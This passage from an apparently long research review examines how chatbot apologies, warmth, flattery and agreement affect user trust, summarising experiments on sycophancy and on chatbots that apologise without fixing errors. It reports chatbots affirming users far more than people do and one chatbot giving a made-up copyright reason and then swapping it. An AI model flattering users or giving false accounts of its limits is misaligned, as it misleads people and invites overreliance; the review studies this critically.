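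OwnYourAI's summary also suggests that a false excuse might sometimes be acceptable, such as when a navigation aid needs to keep its users calm. But a false excuse would defeat the most useful purpose of an explanation, which is to show users when to be careful. A driver who is told that bad weather caused a wrong turn, when the real cause was an outdated map, will be careful in the rain instead of on new roads, which the map may not show.

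Apologies may also put some people at more risk of overtrust than others. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), people who were inclined to trust were more receptive to a robot's apologies, which caused less discomfort than its denials. If the same pattern holds for reliance, apologies will increase reliance most among people who are already likely to rely on a robot too much.

### Why a chatbot can apologise without changing

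A chatbot can produce an apology without any record of the mistake. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by telling it that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot apologised, expressed sympathy, and offered to provide "the correct information this time", but it had to ask what the topic had been. It therefore could not check whether the earlier answer was wrong, let alone correct the cause.

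A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. When a user points out an error, the complaint and the apology become part of the text the model uses to generate its next reply, so the rest of that conversation may improve. A new conversation usually starts without that text, so the model is as likely to make the mistake as before. Some products save notes between conversations, and developers may use complaints to train a later version. Either could produce a lasting correction, but the apology is not evidence of one.

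Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an apology should count:

odds of a fix after the apology = odds before × (chance of an apology if fixed / chance of an apology if not fixed)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague has fixed the cause of an error. The colleague apologises 90% of the time after fixing the cause and 30% of the time otherwise. An apology is three times as likely if the cause has been fixed, so it should raise the user's estimate to about 43%. If a chatbot apologises for 95% of the errors that users point out, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause, its apology is no evidence of a fix and the user's estimate should stay at 20%.

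Magnus and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from moral philosophy, arguing that a chatbot lacks the beliefs, feelings and moral agency required for the weightiest apologies. In the philosopher Nick Smith's account, such an apology requires the offender to commit to reform and prove it by resisting later temptations to reoffend. Users deciding whether to rely on a system can ask the narrower question of whether its apologies predict fewer errors. A machine without feelings could pass that test if its developers programmed it to apologise only after it had recorded the fault and switched off the function that failed.

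The explanations a chatbot gives when it apologises can be as unreliable as its original answers. Magnus and colleagues describe a chatbot running Meta's Llama model that refused to link to its sources, suggesting that this might breach copyright. When the user objected, it withdrew that reason, gave another and apologised again. A user who believed the first explanation would not have learned what the system's limits really were.

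People nevertheless tend to prefer apologies with explanations. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user, and asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. Each apology was a plain "I'm sorry", an explanation of the cause, or an expression of sympathy. Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy after the chatbot gave stereotyped career advice and had no clear preference after it invented a research paper.

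In the scenario with the invented paper, the chatbot gave an explanatory apology, saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification". It then recommended another paper, and Alice replied, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" The researchers had written every scenario so that the correction worked, but Alice couldn't know that, and the apology had given her good reason to look up the second paper before accepting it.

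Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study were less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after it invented a source or made a biased suggestion than after it got a booking time wrong. But the researchers asked which apologies people preferred, not whether they would use a second reference from the chatbot, so the study can't show whether the preferred apologies lead to overtrust. When participants described what chatbots can do, about 15% mentioned that AI improves over time. AI does improve, but a user who expects a particular chatbot to improve because it has apologised may check its next answer less carefully than they should.

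An apology can protect the user if it comes with a change in how the system works. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that robots respond to repeated errors by checking their work, asking a person to confirm it or falling back on a safer method. Similarly, a chatbot that has invented a reference could search for the next reference it gives and show the user the publisher's page, or say that it found nothing.

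## Do chatbots win trust by being polite or by agreeing?

Agreeing seems to win more trust than being polite, at least when people ask a chatbot about their own lives. A friendly tone has smaller and less consistent effects, and heavy flattery can make people suspicious. But a chatbot that favours people's opinions doesn't necessarily make them more certain, because its answers may also contain facts and objections they hadn't considered.

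### Tone, praise and agreement

People often use the word "sycophancy" for warmth, praise and agreement, which designers can change separately. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm going to quit my job on Friday, before I've found another." A warm reply might be "That sounds stressful! How long could you live on your savings?" Praise might be "It takes courage to put yourself first", and agreement might be "Yes, quitting on Friday is the right decision." Only the last reply endorses the plan. A chatbot can also endorse the plan in a flat tone or argue against it warmly.

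Agreeing with a user who has the facts wrong is plainly a mistake, but personal dilemmas often have no correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, outlook or self-image. Such a reply can contradict the user's statement and still take their side, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you".

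### When flattery looks insincere

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied compliments and agreement separately. They had 224 people each discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots took the user's side as soon as the user stated an opinion, and the other two kept giving pros and cons. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and gave many compliments, and the other was neutral and professional.

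Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social being (4.10 versus 3.56 out of 7), and people who had that impression trusted it more. Agreement left people less irritated and defensive, which was also associated with greater trust in the chatbot's knowledge. Combining compliments with agreement was less successful. The table shows how authentic each version seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
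|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang conclude that a chatbot's agreement looks fake and lowers trust when it comes with compliments, but looks genuine and raises trust when the tone is neutral. The crossing pattern in the table is statistically significant (p = 0.033). The gaps in the two rows are only about 1.7 and 1.3 times their standard errors, so neither is convincing alone. The pattern is also in how authentic the chatbot seemed, which Sun and Wang link to trust only indirectly, through a statistical model in which people who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more.

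The compliments may have been too subtle for a fair test. People rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for how complimentary and friendly they were, and the neutral ones 4.81. Because the value of driverless cars is a matter of opinion, it's also impossible to say whether the extra trust was too much.

An early experiment used much more blatant agreement. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. They answered first, then consulted either the standard ChatGPT or a version told to agree with them. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

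Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version, a difference of 36 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 21 to 51). Trust ratings rose among users of the standard version. Ratings fell significantly among users of the sycophantic version only if Carro had shown them the correct answers.

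People who kept using the sycophantic version often doubted it, although their behaviour alone would have suggested that they trusted it. Of the 16 people who followed it throughout without seeing the correct answers, 15 said afterwards that its responses were not reliable or accurate.

People who follow a chatbot that always agrees with them give the same answers as people who ignore it. Suppose a user would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly alone. The chatbot would be right on the same 70, which looks respectable, but it would never correct the other 30. The usual test for over-reliance, which checks whether people abandon a right answer after wrong advice, would find none. The harm would be that the user felt surer of a wrong answer or didn't look it up.

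The people who stopped using Carro's sycophantic chatbot were behaving sensibly, because its answers could only repeat what they already believed. Carro deliberately made the chatbot extremely agreeable, so the result may not apply to subtler ones. She also excluded 70 of 170 participants, some because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers, which could only happen in one of the two groups.

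### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

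The figure of 49 is actually in percentage points. According to the counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, when people gave a clear verdict on a request for advice, they endorsed the user 39% of the time. The models averaged 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. The Decoder reports gaps of 38 to 55 points for individual models.

The 49 seems to be the average of 48 for the requests for advice, 51 for the forum posts and 47 for the harmful actions. If so, it is only partly a comparison with people, because the set of harmful actions included no human replies.

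The forum result is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had blamed, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. Each model had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that chose at random would have cleared about half the authors, close to the 51% that the models did clear. To show that the models were lenient and not just poor judges, the researchers would also need posts whose authors the forum had cleared. The requests for advice provide better evidence of leniency.

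Most replies to those requests gave no clear verdict. The endorsement rates exclude these replies, but this table includes them, using the counts in the preprint.

| Reply to a request for advice | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly did not | 19% | 3% |
| Gave no clear verdict | 68% | 72% |

Counted this way, the models still endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48. The difference in criticism is larger, with people offering it about six times as often as the models did. A user who gets three pleasant replies may not realise that the chatbot hardly ever tells anyone they are wrong.

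### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first, 804 people imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum. In all four, readers had blamed the author. Participants then read an AI reply that either cleared or blamed them. In the last, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that sided either with them or with the other side. The table compares the agreeing AI with the disagreeing one.

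| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

When people wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the messages.

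In the other experiment, with 801 people, researchers labelled the same replies as written by either an AI or a person. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their view of the dispute. That fits Nass and Moon's argument that people respond socially to computers even when they know what they are dealing with.

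If we take the forum's verdict as the right answer, the imagined disputes are evidence of misplaced trust, because people trusted the AI that wrongly agreed with them slightly more than the one that rightly disagreed. The real disputes had no such verdict, and the researchers had picked ambiguous kinds of conflict, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves and apologise less.

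The experiments also can't show how much of the difference came from agreement. The disagreeing chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Talking to it might have lowered people's confidence, while talking to the agreeing chatbot might have barely changed it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

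A later experiment, with 1,099 participants, did compare agreement with neutrality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that after one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used a neutral one, and were no less willing to see that person's point of view. This suggests that criticism caused some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. But the two teams asked different questions, and someone can understand the other person's point of view and still not want to apologise.

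### An agreeable chatbot can still change minds

The best evidence on whether sycophantic advice entrenches people comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. The tasks included splitting money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and choosing how much paid work to take on.

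For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then chose with no further help, after a chat of about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with a more sycophantic one. The instructions for the two chatbots differed by one sentence, which told the sycophantic chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who had leaned towards a high answer, such as giving a stranger a lot, with those of people who had leaned towards a low one. If chatting entrenches people, it should widen the gap between the two groups. The change is

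change in gap = effect of the chat on people leaning high − effect on people leaning low

With the ordinary chatbot, people leaning high came down by 0.113 standard deviations and people leaning low went up by 0.103, so the gap between them shrank by 0.216 standard deviations.

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that favoured the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations |
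|---|---|---|
| No chat | None | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The result surprised experts. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it also raised objections. When one participant was leaning towards signing up for a lot of counting work, the chatbot said this could increase their earnings, then warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect. Someone who leans towards an option has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so one good reason against it may change their choice more than several reasons in favour.

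In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot, which supports this explanation. The more sycophantic version reduced errors less, though the difference was not always significant, and made people more certain of their answers. This combination is worrying even when the chatbot doesn't change people's choices, because people who feel certain have less reason to check.

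Agreement had more influence than praise. The share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how far a chat would shift people's choices than ratings of how agreeable the chatbot sounded, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

### How both results can hold

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a chatbot that told people they were wrong. Their findings can both be right, because advice from a mildly sycophantic chatbot can be better than no advice and still worse than advice from a candid one.

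Sycophancy itself pushed people in the same direction in both studies. When Conlon and Schwardmann raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, the gap between the groups widened by 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, the effects of the chatbot's information and its bias would cancel out at a share of about 80%, and a higher share would entrench people in their views. Nobody has tested a chatbot that one-sided on these tasks. The 80% figure probably also depends on how much useful information the chatbot offers.

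A chatbot has less to offer someone in a quarrel than someone deciding how much to save. It can explain compound interest, but it knows only one side of an argument between two sisters. If it also doesn't ask how the other sister sees things, it has little basis for questioning the user's account. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages.

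People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel than in an earnings forecast. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved.

Their experiment doesn't rule out overtrust either. Moving towards the middle is a mistake for someone whose first leaning was right, and the researchers didn't give deliberately wrong advice to see who would accept it. But on average the advice improved accuracy, so relying on it was mostly justified.

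### Do people want more agreement?

The studies also seem to disagree about whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% preferred to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random.

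The likely reason is that Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. When they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People may want some agreement, get about as much as they want from existing products, and find any more unhelpful. This explanation fits Carro's finding that participants abandoned a chatbot that did nothing but agree. The topic probably matters too, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to bring personal problems.

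People who preferred the sycophantic chatbot mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In Lee and See's terms, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot for its apparent purpose, or goodwill, and not its performance. So people may like a chatbot that agrees with them and still not overestimate how often it is right.

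People may still rely on a sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, although they were no more certain of their own views. Every version had the same instructions for tone, so these effects came from agreement, not warm wording.

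Close friends and family remained their first choice for advice, but they preferred them to the chatbot by 0.37 points less, on a seven-point scale, than people with the neutral version did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Users can see when a robot keeps getting lost, but they may never get clear evidence that a chatbot's personal advice was bad. Someone who doesn't apologise to their sister, for example, can't see how the conversation would have gone if they had.

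### The same answers in a warmer tone

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to keep the content of the answers the same. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did this by writing neutral answers and having a chatbot rewrite them warmly. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

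The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. They saw the chatbot's answer to every question, and three of its answers were right and three were wrong. Each page had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded which other pages people opened.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. The wrong answers differed only in style, so this is evidence that a warm style can cause over-reliance without any change in competence. But the design doesn't separate tone from praise, because the warm style included compliments such as "Amazing question!"

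Being able to check the answers didn't solve the problem. Some people checked nearly everything and others trusted the chatbot by default, and whether they checked depended more on the person than on the answer. People's behavior also varied with how much they trusted chatbots in general. But Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, so people who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have lowered their ratings.

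People who checked with another AI tool tended to answer more accurately, but those who opened ordinary web pages did not. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, so web searches might help more with easier questions.

Warmth had less effect in a second experiment from the same group. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't relate its arguments to the person's job or hobbies.

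In every condition, more than half the people who had first approved the budget changed their minds (54% to 60%). Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed that share or significantly affected trust. A neutral assistant without personal references lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but adding both warmth and personal references left it about as strong.

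The 7-point result is uncertain because the experiment could reliably detect only somewhat larger effects. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a decision about flood risk. The experiment also can't show overtrust, because the experts and the assistant both offered invented opinions, so people who sided with the assistant weren't making a mistake.

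The two results may differ because people rely on tone when they are unsure of a fact and want the right answer. The flood scenario had no right answer, and a bad decision had no consequences. Both neutral chatbots also scored above the midpoint for warmth, so the comparison was between a friendly chatbot and a very friendly one.

Cheng and colleagues ran a third test of tone in the first of their experiments on disputes, where half the replies were warm and humanlike and half were machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Agreement increased trust in the AI's integrity less when the replies were warm, although that result was only just significant. This resembles Sun and Wang's finding that agreement looks less sincere when it comes with compliments.

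Tone had no detectable effect on trust or decisions in the flood scenario or on how people judged a dispute, but it made people accept more wrong answers to factual questions. Agreement had an effect in most of the studies of personal problems, even when the tone stayed the same. The exception was Ibrahim and colleagues' study of conflicts, in which people blamed the other person no more after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral one.

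### When training for warmth changes the answers

Yazan and colleagues rewrote finished answers, but a company that wants a warmer chatbot may instead train the model on warm replies. That training can change what the model says as well as how it says it. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others, which found that training language models to show even superficial warmth can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

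If so, warmth would cause overtrust in two ways, by making people more willing to accept an answer and by making the answer more likely to be wrong. Experiments that hold the answers constant measure only the first effect.

The earlier example of a plain and a courteous assistant shows how much the second could matter. When both were right 80% of the time, courtesy raised users' accuracy from 78% to 83%, with users of the courteous version following 90% of its right recommendations and rejecting 53% of its wrong ones. Now suppose that training for courtesy lowers that version's competence to p. Its users would do no better than users of the plain version when

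0.90p + 0.53(1 − p) = 0.78

which gives a p of about 68%. A fall from 80% to 75% would still leave them slightly better off, while a fall to 65% would leave them worse off.

This calculation assumes that the new errors are as easy to notice as the old ones. They probably aren't if they come from sycophancy, because the chatbot is then repeating the user's own mistakes. An ordinary error might contradict something the user knows, but someone who already believes that Venezuela has the second-highest number of plant species won't notice anything wrong when a chatbot agrees. If the new errors are harder to notice, a smaller fall in competence could cancel the benefit.

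A model's average accuracy on a standard test may not reveal sycophancy. If the questions don't include the user's opinion, a sycophantic model has nothing to agree with and may score as well as a candid one. To detect it, developers would need to ask each question at least twice, once without an opinion and once with the user confidently stating a wrong answer.

### Advice is different from a permission request

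The chatbots in these experiments answered questions, discussed decisions or commented on disputes. None proposed an action and waited for approval, so the experiments can't show whether asking permission raises trust, or whether people would approve more bad actions from a warm assistant than from a neutral one.

The result on wrong factual answers is a reason to worry that a friendly prompt like "You've done so much today! Shall I clear out these old files for you?" might get more approvals than "Delete 40 files?" But people may read a prompt about their own files more carefully than a trivia answer, or they may click through it from habit whatever its tone. Testing this would require varying the tone of the prompts while keeping the proposed actions the same.

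A permission request invites the user to agree with the chatbot, whereas in sycophancy the chatbot agrees with the user. A veto protects users best when the system has misunderstood what they want, and less when it has understood them but what they want is unwise. For example, if a furious employee asks an assistant to draft a resignation letter, and the assistant praises their courage and asks "Shall I send it?", they will probably say yes.
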